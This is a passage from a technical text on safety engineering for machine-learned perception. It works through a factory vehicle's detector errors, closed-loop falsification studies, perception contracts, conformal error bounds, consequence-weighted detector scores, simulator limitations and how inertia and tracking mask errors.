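- *wrong*, for a wrong setting or data value;
- *invalid*, for data that may conflict with other components;
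- *incomplete*, for missing data;
- *perturbed*, for data that an attacker has altered;
- *incapable*, for data that nobody can label.

Qi and colleagues use the example of an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera and a neural network. At the level of the whole machine, the team considers "no action" and identifies an erratic path as the result, because the current pushes the vehicle around when it does nothing. One cause is a temporary loss of camera data. Possible remedies include an acoustic guidance system and keeping a maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. At the development level, the team considers "wrong label", which leads to low accuracy. One cause is human error in labelling, and one remedy is to check the labels. Qi and colleagues call this a *latent hazard*, since a bad label cannot cause a collision by itself.

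A related method, SHARD, applies guide words to the flow of information between components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it for a robot that helps with breast imaging. The analysts record each deviation in a table that includes columns for its effects and for "Detection and Protection", so they consider danger and detectability together.

For the factory detector, "no" could mean a person who never appears in the output, "late" a position that arrives after the vehicle has moved on, and "more" a reported person who isn't there. These words are prompts and do not guarantee a complete list. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* stresses that SHARD depends on the analysts' creativity, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause. For learned models, the team should also add a column for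 the situation. Without it, they might write "misses a person" once and give it one rating for all situations.

### The factory vehicle's errors

Missed detections are the easiest errors to sort, because a simple rule gives the point at which they become dangerous. Each missed frame brings the vehicle 0.2 m closer, and it needs 3 m to stop. Suppose a person who stands still first comes into view d metres ahead, and the detector misses them in the first n frames. The vehicle then stops with

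d − 3 − 0.2n

metres to spare, and a negative result means that it hits them. The detector can therefore miss up to 5(d − 3) frames without a collision. That allows 10 frames for a person who comes into view at 5 m, but at 3.1 m a single missed frame is too many.

The table applies this rule and adds other kinds of error. The "Dangerous when" column ignores the laser scanner, as the definition of a dangerous error requires.

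| Error | Usual effect | Dangerous when | What could notice it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant miss: the detector misses a person 14 m ahead for ten frames | The vehicle stops with 9 m to spare instead of 11 m | The misses continue for more than 55 frames | The scanner, but only within 3.5 m |
| Close miss in one frame: a person steps out 5 m ahead | The vehicle stops with 1.8 m to spare instead of 2 m | The person steps out between 3 and 3.2 m ahead | The scanner |
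| Persistent miss: the detector never finds a crouching person | None, if the person is outside the vehicle's path | The person is in the path | The scanner, but only within 3.5 m |
| False detection: the detector reports a shadow as a person | The vehicle stops and the delivery is late | Someone is following too closely to stop | Later frames, if the error is brief |
| Wrong distance: the detector places a person 10 m away at 9 m | The vehicle brakes as it should | The error moves the person out of the planned path | Other frames, if the estimate jumps |
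| Late output: a detection arrives 0.3 s late | The vehicle stops 0.6 m further on | The person steps out between 3 and 3.6 m ahead | A time stamp on each image |
| Accurate output: the detector places a worker on a ladder beside the path | None, if the ladder is also outside the path | The foot of the ladder is in the path | The scanner |

The persistent miss is the worst of these errors. It is dangerous whenever the person is in the vehicle's path, and comparing one frame with the next does not reveal it, because the person is missed in every frame. Missing a nearby person in a single frame rarely matters. If people were equally likely to step out anywhere between 3 and 15 m ahead, one missed frame would turn a safe stop into a collision in 1 case in 60. Even then, the vehicle would be moving at less than 0.7 m/s on contact, although that could still injure someone with their back to a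 wall.

A less obvious danger is a distance error that makes a person appear to be outside the vehicle's planned path. Suppose the vehicle is about to turn into a side aisle 6 m ahead, and a person is standing 5 m ahead. If the detector places them at 8 m, they appear to be beyond the turning, so the vehicle drives on. The same error on a straight aisle would make no difference, because the person would still appear to be in the path.

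The last column lists only what a check could do in principle. A real *runtime monitor*, a component that judges whether to trust the model's output, would miss some of these errors. Some checks would also delay correct responses. The planning software brakes as soon as one frame shows a person. If it waited for a second frame to confirm the detection, a shadow mistaken for a person in only one frame would no longer stop the vehicle, but every correct stop would begin 0.1 s later.

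### When a false alarm is dangerous

A needless stop can cause a collision, although it looks like the factory's safest error and the IEC 61508 grid would class it as safe. Suppose a worker is driving a tow truck behind the vehicle, both moving at 2 m/s. The vehicle brakes for a shadow, and the worker starts braking equally hard 1.5 s later. The gap between them shrinks by 2 × 1.5 = 3 m as they slow down, so the truck hits the vehicle if it was less than 3 m behind. The laser scanner faces forwards, so it does not prevent this.

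The same calculation applies to cars that brake for no visible reason, which drivers call *phantom braking*. In February 2022, after more than 300 complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The investigation initially covered an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022) and eventually covered 695,000.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car on adaptive cruise control at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. This suggests that the camera system sometimes mistook shadows for obstacles,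 but NHTSA did not identify a cause.

If one of these cars slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind does the same 1.5 s later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 m. A driver who had left a two-second gap at 70 mph would still have more than 50 m, but one who was 9 m behind would hit the car. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which would make the gap shrink less. NHTSA concluded that the gaps to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

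Complaints also fell sharply after Tesla updated its software in early 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the probe closed. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The Tesla record therefore supports treating this kind of false alarm as low-risk in the conditions drivers met, but it does not show that needless braking is safe in general.

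Needless braking by vehicles from Zoox, which develops driverless taxis, contributed to injuries. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers only 258 vehicles, but NHTSA found that hard braking by their driving software had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, saying it might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". The company had already updated the software on all the affected vehicles by November 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation after the recall.

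Cars with human drivers have had the problem too. In 2024 NHTSA extended an investigation into automatic emergency braking on Honda's CR-V and Accord after 1,294 complaints that the brakes came on by mistake. Across all its sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limitations. Neither the Honda nor the Zoox case shows that a learned model was at fault, but mistaken braking is just as dangerous to a driver behind whatever the cause.

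The Tesla case also shows why a classification may stop being valid. In mid-2021, Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with that change. A false detection that a second sensor's readings used to contradict may trigger braking once that sensor is gone. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which presents a hazard analysis method for AI systems, treats retraining, updates and wider use as sources of hazard because they can outpace existing safeguards. In the factory, the engineers should review the table if they retrain the detector or replace the camera, or if managers start sending tow trucks down the same aisle.

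## Testing which errors lead to a hazard in the closed loop

For the factory vehicle, a one-line calculation shows how many missed frames are too many. No such formula exists for a car with radar, a camera and a controller that switches between several modes, so engineers have to simulate the whole car to find out which errors are dangerous. They cannot simulate every case, because a 1,000-by-600-pixel colour camera can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. The car could also be at any speed and distance when it receives each image.

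Testing the model alone produces a list of mistakes without showing which of them lead to a hazard. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposes first analysing the surrounding system with a very simple stand-in for the model. Engineers then look for the real model's mistakes only in situations where the system depends on it.

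### A perfect model and one that is always wrong

The method starts from a requirement for the whole machine, such as "the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero". *Falsification* means searching for a run that breaks the requirement. The search has five steps:

1. Simulate the machine with a perfect model, whose output always matches the truth, and record which starting conditions (for example, which speeds and distances) are safe.
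2. Do the same with a model that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect model but unsafe with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Search for inputs that the real model gets wrong, but only in situations that belong to this region.
5. Replay those mistakes in the full simulation and check whether the machine breaks the requirement.

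The first two steps need no pictures, because the output of a perfect or always-wrong model depends only on whether an obstacle is there, so the engineers have to vary only a few numbers. The search through pictures takes a lot of computation, but it comes later and covers a much smaller set of situations.

If a starting condition is unsafe even with a perfect model, the cause is something other than the model, perhaps weak brakes or a car that is already too close. If it is safe even when the model is always wrong, the rest of the system is enough to prevent the hazard.

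The table applies the first three steps to the factory vehicle, travelling at 2 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 2.5 m in the 2.5 s the vehicle takes to stop, so the vehicle needs 5.5 m instead of 3 m. The laser scanner triggers at 3.5 m, which is too late.

| Situation | Safe with a perfect detector | Safe with an always-wrong detector | Where errors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stands still, no scanner | Beyond 3 m | Never | Beyond 3 m |
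| Person stands still, scanner works | Beyond 3 m | Beyond 3 m | Nowhere |
| Person walks towards the vehicle, scanner works | Beyond 5.5 m | Never | Beyond 5.5 m |

The definition of a dangerous error ignores safeguards, so engineers who want to find all such errors should leave the scanner out of the simulation. Running the simulation again with the scanner shows which of those errors the vehicle is still exposed to, such as failing to detect a person walking towards the vehicle.

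### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away, at up to 40 mph. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 m. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier, which puts the braking system into a warning mode when it detects a vehicle. The classifier therefore matters only beyond 30 m. The region of uncertainty is the part of that range where the always-wrong classifier leads to a collision and the perfect one does not.

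To find real mistakes, they generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations of these values. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road, which suggested that its training data had too few such pictures. Both networks are old, so their error rates don't show how well a current detector would work, but the method for sorting their mistakes is still useful.

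The researchers then chose speeds and distances in the region of uncertainty, paired them with pictures that AlexNet was likely to get wrong, and ran the full simulation:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet's output | Robustness value | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Misses the car | −24.60 | Yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | −23.86 | Yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Misses the car | −24.38 | Yes |
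| 24 mph | 35 m | Misses the car | 7.40 | No |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | 7.67 | No |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Misses the car | 9.93 | No |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Detects the car | 9.09 | No |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Detects the car | 12.41 | No |

A *robustness value* measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement. Because the requirement is that the distance always stays above zero, the value is the smallest distance in the run:

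ρ = min over t of dist(t)

A value of 7.67 means that the car never came closer than 7.67 m to the obstacle. A negative value means a collision, and it can go as low as −24.60 because the simulated car passes through the obstacle and keeps going. The search software can adjust the starting conditions to lower the value until it falls below zero. However, the value is a poor measure of harm because it does not reflect the car's speed at impact.

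The last two rows show a test of whether the missed detection caused the collision. Dreossi and colleagues kept the speed and distance the same but moved the car sideways in the picture, to a position where AlexNet detected it. The collision no longer occurred, so the missed detection had caused it.

The results don't follow a simple pattern. At 25 mph, missing a car 40 m away leads to a collision, but missing one 45 m away does not, and the robustness value jumps by 32 between the two. At 24 mph, the controlled car stops in time even from 35 m. The jumps probably come from the controller switching between its warning and braking modes. An engineer who tested only 35 m and 45 m would therefore have been wrong to assume that every distance in between was safe.

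Inception-v3 missed a car in one picture but correctly classified the similar pictures around it. This error had no effect because the picture corresponded to a distance of 4.88 m, where the braking system uses radar and ignores the classifier. From that distance, the simulated car crashes at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the classifier detects anything.

A yes-or-no requirement can miss errors that make an unavoidable crash worse. If someone steps out 2 m in front of the factory vehicle, it hits them even with a perfect detector, so this case falls outside the region of uncertainty. But without the scanner, a detection still halves the energy of the impact. The engineers could include such errors by using a requirement that limits impact speed.

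In a second study, the car had only a camera and a small network trained to recognise cows on the road. The network was 95 per cent accurate on the validation images. When the researchers replayed images it got wrong, most led to a collision. Unlike the first car, this one had no radar to make up for a missed detection.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, applied the same reasoning to research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Not every such input causes harm, so they argued that researchers should look for the ones that make the whole system violate its requirements.

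Later work tested complete driving software. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes 1,200 simulation rounds with Apollo, an open-source driving system. Only 11 rounds ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination, even though the tests targeted weaknesses in perception. Perception and planning both contributed to the collisions, so a better detector would have been only one way to prevent them.

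All these searches can find dangerous errors but cannot show that none remain. Dreossi and colleagues varied three features of one road scene, so their search would have missed a collision that depends on rain or an unusual vehicle.

### Whether "always wrong" is the worst case

The method discards every starting condition that is safe even when the model is always wrong. This is reasonable only if no other pattern of errors could do more damage, which is often but not always true. In the junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, for example, permanent errors raised the odds of a collision more than intermittent ones did.

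Suppose the factory vehicle starts from rest in an empty aisle, with a tow truck waiting behind it. An always-wrong detector reports a person in every frame, so the vehicle never moves and nobody gets hurt. A detector that occasionally makes this mistake lets the vehicle reach 2 m/s and then makes it brake, and the truck, following too closely, hits it. Comparing the perfect detector with the always-wrong one would exclude this situation from the region of uncertainty, because both are safe.

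Intermittent errors can also interact with the software's memory. Many systems have a *tracker*, which links detections from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car following another on a highway. When the car in front briefly disappeared from the perceived scene and came back, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average. More than a quarter of these runs ended in a collision. The result shows that an error can keep causing harm after the detector's output is correct again. It does not show that brief losses are worse than permanent ones, since a car that never detects the vehicle ahead would presumably hit it too.

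The order of the errors can matter more than their number. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. On these figures, the detector could miss eight of every nine frames in a regular pattern without the tracker ever losing the vehicle, but only 14 misses in the whole journey would cause a crash if they came in a row at the wrong moment.

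Engineers can deal with this by testing patterns between the two extremes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaced Apollo's perception software with an error model that switches at random between detecting an object and missing it. The model has separate settings for the share of time an object goes undetected and the average length of each gap in detection. For the factory vehicle, engineers could use such a model to test a detector that misses 20 per cent of frames in gaps of a tenth of a second, and then one that misses the same share in gaps of six seconds.

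"Always wrong" also has no clear meaning for a model that estimates a quantity. A classifier that reports either "car" or "no car" has only one wrong answer for each input, but a distance estimate can be too high or too low by any amount, so engineers need to know how large an error the machine can tolerate.

### How large an error the loop can tolerate

A *perception contract* is a limit on a model's errors that is strict enough to keep the whole machine safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it using a set R of safe states that the machine should never leave. For each true state x in R, the contract gives a set M(x) of outputs that the model may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

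- *Conformance*: in every state in R, and in all the stated surroundings, the model's output is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: if the machine is in R and the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in R stays there, because each step leads to another state in R. The model can be inaccurate as long as its errors stay within the contract.

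Suppose the factory's planning software brakes only when the detector places a person within 5 m. The vehicle needs 3 m to stop and moves 0.2 m between frames, so for a person standing still, the estimate may be too long by up to

5 − 3 − 0.2 = 1.8 m

The contract can allow estimates that are too short by any amount, because they only make the vehicle brake earlier. Braking earlier could still cause a collision with a tow truck behind, so a contract that covers that hazard would need a second limit. If the detector misses a person completely, it gives no estimate and breaks the contract.

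The correctness condition here can be checked with arithmetic. Conformance is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that the detector stays within 1.8 m for every posture, kind of lighting and object that might hide part of a person. Engineers usually check it on recorded data, which may leave out cases such as crouching workers.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses contracts to analyse aircraft that land using a camera, and cites earlier work on lane following and on drones flying in formation. These analyses take place before the machine operates. During operation the true state is unknown, so nobody can tell which outputs the contract allows.

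Miao and colleagues avoid this by using the contract in reverse. For each output of the model, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If a reading could mean the car ahead is between 12 and 20 m away, the controller acts as if it were 12 m away. They prove that this keeps the machine safe as long as the model conforms to the contract.

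They tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it was safe in the nine with clear skies and unsafe in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the journeys took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

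In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the proof's condition did not hold. Miao and colleagues had trained a second neural network on about 5,000 examples to estimate the sets, and on new data 91.2 per cent of the true states fell inside them. The proof is correct, but it moves the uncertainty from the first network to the second. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns these sets from data has the same problem.

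*Reachability analysis* is another way to use a limit on errors. Given the limit, the software calculates every state the machine could reach within a certain time and checks whether any is unsafe. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that worst-case limits for a neural network may require strong assumptions, so they use statistical limits from a technique called *conformal prediction*.

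In its simplest form, the engineers record the largest error in each of N test runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. To get a limit that holds with probability 1 − α, they take the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 runs and a target of 95 per cent, this is the 951st smallest error. A new run stays below it with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the test runs.

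A single error limit for every situation can be too loose to prove anything, because a few difficult places determine it. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a limit for each. In their model of a small racing car that navigates by laser, most of the large errors occurred near a corner. With separate limits, they showed at 95 per cent confidence that the car would stay about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds of driving. The calculation took more than 200 hours. In a simpler example with a car climbing a hill, the finest division made the calculated set of reachable states about a fifth smaller than the best earlier method did, but took 256 hours instead of 48.

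A confidence of 95 per cent is low for a safety case, since up to one run in 20 could exceed the limits, although exceeding them does not necessarily mean hitting a wall. Stronger claims require far more runs because the position in the sorted list cannot be greater than N. The simple method needs at least 9,999 runs for a probability of 99.99 per cent, and about a billion to reduce the chance of exceeding the limits to one in a billion.

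### Scores that weight errors by their consequences

Developers can use contracts and reachability analysis to judge whether a particular machine is safe. They also want a quick way to compare detectors and decide which errors to fix first. One approach is to run the planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and score the detector by how much the two plans differ.

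Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive over the next few seconds, as a probability for each position on a grid. Their score, the *planning KL-divergence*, measures how much these probabilities change when the network receives the detector's output instead of the true objects, so a perfect detector scores zero. Missing a distant parked car changes the plan very little, but a false detection directly ahead can change it from driving on to stopping.

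People judged 75 scenes in which the planning score and a standard score disagreed about which set of errors was more dangerous. They sided with the planning score in 79 per cent of 730 responses. This is weak evidence about safety because the study measured opinions rather than collisions, and some comments suggested that participants had not understood the task.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, used consequences to train the model as well as to judge it. If s is the true state and ŝ the model's estimate, they replace the ordinary loss L with

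L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ρ is the risk of making the error ŝ − s in state s, and λ sets how much that risk counts. Developers calculate the risk from the future cost of the error in the closed loop, assuming a pattern of later errors. They can base it on the average cost or only on the worst outcomes.

In one of their examples, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. Suppose the pendulum is leaning 0.2 radians to the right. If the model estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back to the left. If it estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. The second error is much riskier, but an ordinary loss penalizes both equally because they are the same size. With the ordinary loss, the pendulum stayed within its limits for an average of 234 steps out of 500. With the new loss, the average was 492.

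Corso and colleagues also generated more training data for the states where errors matter most. They weighted each state by the risk with the worst possible error minus the risk with no error. The weight works like a graded version of the region of uncertainty. It is low when a collision is unavoidable and highest when there is just enough time to avoid one. For a person who steps out in front of the factory vehicle, the weight would peak just beyond 3 m.

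Corso and colleagues tested both changes on a simulated aircraft that detects other aircraft by camera, in 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near miss or worse if it took no action. The extra data reduced near mid-air collisions by 33 per cent, the new loss alone reduced them slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37 per cent. The method does not guarantee safety, and it assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state, so it does not cover systems that combine frames over time. For the aircraft, they treated false alarms as harmless to safety, but false alarms can be dangerous in a vehicle with traffic behind it.

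Another drawback, explained in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), is that a score that depends on a planner applies only to that planner, so developers should not compare scores from different planners. If the factory changed its planning software to steer around people instead of stopping, a detector's score could change even though the detector's output stayed the same.

Other scores use geometry instead of the planner. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) check whether the detector's box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it puts the object further away than it is. Either mistake could lead the car to drive into occupied space. When they trained a driving model to give more weight to the parts of objects nearest the car, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent. Kaul and colleagues use two scores, one for the continued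 braking that a false detection would cause and one for the peak braking that a missed object would require.

### How well the scores predict collisions

The evidence is mixed on whether a score that takes account of consequences predicts collisions better than plain accuracy does. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same driving software, drove 36 routes in CARLA with each, and compared the number of collisions with several scores. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their own earlier simulations. The table gives the strength of each correlation, from 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

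| Score | Schreier | Liao |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, a standard measure of accuracy | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, direction and speed | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted towards nearby objects | 0.955 | – |
| Liao's combined safety score | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 | – |

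In both comparisons, the best score used simple geometry to give extra weight to errors that are likely to matter. The scores based on changes in the plan did worse than ordinary accuracy, possibly because changing the plan does not always make it worse. If a false detection makes a car slow down on an empty road, for example, the plan changes a lot but nobody is in danger. Schreier and colleagues did not test Philion's score itself, but their result is a good reason not to rely on planner-based scores alone.

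The differences at the top of the table may not be reliable. With 16 detectors, a 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes 0.955. Schreier and colleagues also took half their detectors from midway through training, which widened the range of quality and probably raised all the correlations. They calculated the scores on the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas developers normally use a separate set of recordings. Liao and colleagues tested a score they had designed themselves.

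The correlation between average precision and collisions is 0.903 in one comparison and 0.699 in the other. It therefore depends on the detectors, the driving software and the roads, and developers cannot assume that it will be the same for their own vehicle.

Accuracy is a worse guide to driving quality for models that turn images directly into driving commands. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average error in predicting an expert's actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered more simulated towns and found an even weaker relationship. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 per cent in the CARLA simulator.

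Even a score with a high correlation may not pick out the dangerous errors. More accurate detectors tend to make fewer errors of every kind, including dangerous ones, so accuracy can rank detectors fairly well without identifying any particular danger. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car that approaches a junction without detecting another car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, a safety score for the scene falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars get closer. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects.

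The factory could therefore use ordinary accuracy, preferably weighted towards nearby people, to reduce a long list of detectors to a few. This is also much faster than simulation, as Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's scores and three days to test it in the closed loop. The factory would still need closed-loop tests to find out which errors of the remaining detectors could hurt someone.

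### What simulators get wrong

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, so the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Philion and colleagues used recorded data partly because they considered simulators' estimates of real-world performance biased. But the car in a recording cannot react to an error, a limit that also applies to the datasets Kaul and colleagues used.

A simulator's images can differ from what the model would see in reality. Dreossi and colleagues' pictures showed one car on one desert road, and a network may fail on such pictures and succeed on real ones, or the reverse. Piazzoni and colleagues avoid artificial images by simulating the detector's errors directly, but their results depend on how well the error model matches the real detector. If the error model spreads missed frames at random and the real detector misses a crouching worker for six seconds,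 the simulation will make the vehicle look much safer than it is.

Errors in the simulated physics change the conditions under which model errors appear to matter. Suppose the factory's simulator assumes a deceleration of 1 m/s², but the vehicle manages only 0.8 m/s² on a dusty floor. Its stopping distance is then 1 + 4/1.6 = 3.5 m instead of 3 m. In the simulator, a detection at 3.2 m would prevent a collision, but on the real floor it would come too late. The laser scanner would also stop the simulated vehicle half a metre from a person standing still, while the real vehicle would stop with no space left.

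Timing errors are easy to overlook. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes tests with a real quadcopter that used a camera to find its landing pad. The main source of error was a lack of synchronisation between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position, rather than the recognition of the pad. As a result, the software combined measurements from slightly different moments. A simulator that updates every sensor at the same instant would not reproduce this error.

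Some researchers have begun to check their simulated results on real machines. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* includes tests on a small-scale vehicle because its authors considered simulated physics and images too simple. Crashing a small vehicle costs little, but it does not have the weight, brakes or surroundings of a full-sized one.

Engineers can check a simulated collision more easily than a simulated success. If the simulator shows the factory vehicle hitting a crouching worker, they can put a dummy beside a pallet and repeat the approach. A million simulated runs without a collision give them no single test to repeat, and conditions that the simulator leaves out may still cause an accident.

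## How physics, filtering and feedback absorb errors

Most single-frame mistakes go undetected on board the factory vehicle and have almost no effect on it, even with the laser scanner switched off. In this *passive masking*, the vehicle's weight, the way its software combines frames and the space around it can all keep an undetected error from producing hazardous behaviour. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions, and most fail when an error lasts too long.

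### Inertia

A force has to act for some time before it noticeably changes a heavy machine's speed. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, and its detector, which processes ten frames per second, falsely reports a person in one frame. If the planning software brakes at 1 m/s² and releases the brakes as soon as the next frame is clear, the vehicle brakes for 0.1 s and loses 0.1 m/s, a twentieth of its speed. If the false detection lasts for 20 frames, or two seconds, the same braking stops the vehicle.

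The planning software described earlier commands a full stop after one detection, so it lacks this protection against false alarms, but it handles missed frames better when the person is real. If the software instead released the brakes on every missed frame, a detector that missed the person in 5 per cent of frames would increase the braking distance from 2 m to about 2.1 m, and one that missed the person in half the frames would double it to 4 m.

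Kaul and colleagues score false detections by multiplying the average braking they would require by how long they last. In one recording, the perception software reported a nonexistent object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking was fairly gentle, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s for a car travelling at about 8 m/s. In another recording, a false object that required mild braking for 12 seconds scored almost twice as high as one that required four times as much braking for 1.5 seconds.

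Inertia protects a light, agile machine much less. A small drone can change direction within a few tenths of a second, so a few bad frames may send it off course. Inertia also slows the response to correct commands, which is why the factory vehicle needs 2 m to stop for a real person.

### Averaging and tracking

Software can produce a similar effect by changing its estimates gradually. A simple filter updates its estimate of a person's position with each frame:

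new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

With a filter gain of K = 0.2, a 1 m measurement error in a single frame shifts the estimate by only 20 cm, and later frames reduce the error further. If every measurement is wrong by 1 m in the same direction, the estimate is off by 89 cm after ten frames. Averaging therefore reduces errors that vary from frame to frame but does not remove constant ones.

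A filter like this also lags. As the vehicle approaches a person at 2 m/s, the filtered distance is 0.8 m too long. A *Kalman filter* reduces the lag by predicting the object's current position from its estimated speed, then correcting the prediction with the new measurement.

Many driving systems use a Kalman filter inside their tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a typical tracker decides which objects exist. At 30 frames a second, it accepts a new object only after six frames (0.2 s) of consistent detections and deletes an old one only after 60 frames (two seconds) without any, so briefer false detections and misses do not add or remove objects. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to hide an object in more than 98 per cent of frames to remove it from the tracker reliably.

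*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) calls a miss *momentary* when the detector fails in one frame but succeeds in the frames before and after. A tracker is well suited to bridging such gaps, though how long a gap it can bridge depends on its settings.

However, if the factory detector misses a crouching worker from the start, the tracker has no track to continue. A tracker can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues showed that if the detector puts an object in the wrong place for two or three frames, the tracker may infer a false direction of travel and keep projecting the object along it after the detector has recovered.

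Waiting for several frames filters out false alarms but delays the response to real objects. In the highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 42 per cent of runs, and in almost three-quarters of those runs it lasted less than 0.3 s. One remedy they tested made the controller wait until a detection had persisted for a short time.

### Misses that come in runs

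The chance that frames will make up for one another depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a person steps out 5 m ahead of the factory vehicle and stands still. The detector has ten frames before the vehicle reaches the 3 m stopping distance. If it misses 5 per cent of frames independently, the chance that it misses all ten is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose that the detector misses one person in a thousand in every frame, perhaps because of their posture or clothing, and misses everyone else 5 per cent of the time as before. The chance of ten misses in a row is now about one in a thousand, which is ten billion times higher. But the overall miss rate per frame is

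0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 5.1 per cent

so an engineer who looked only at this rate would hardly notice the difference.

Temporary misses can have a large effect. In a simple version of Piazzoni and colleagues' error model, a gap in detection has the same probability of ending in every frame. If the detector misses 5 per cent of frames and the average gap lasts L frames, the chance of missing ten consecutive frames is 0.05 × (1 − 1/L)⁹.

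| Average gap | Miss rate per frame | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 frame (independent misses) | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2 frames | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 frames | 5% | 1 in 150 |
| 10 frames | 5% | 1 in 50 |

In practice, missed detections come in runs. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that the standard mathematical model for tracking assumes that detections are independent from one moment to the next, although those close together in time are highly correlated. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) criticises the related assumption that every object is equally likely to be detected. The chance of detection depends on how much of the object is visible, which usually changes little from one frame to the next.

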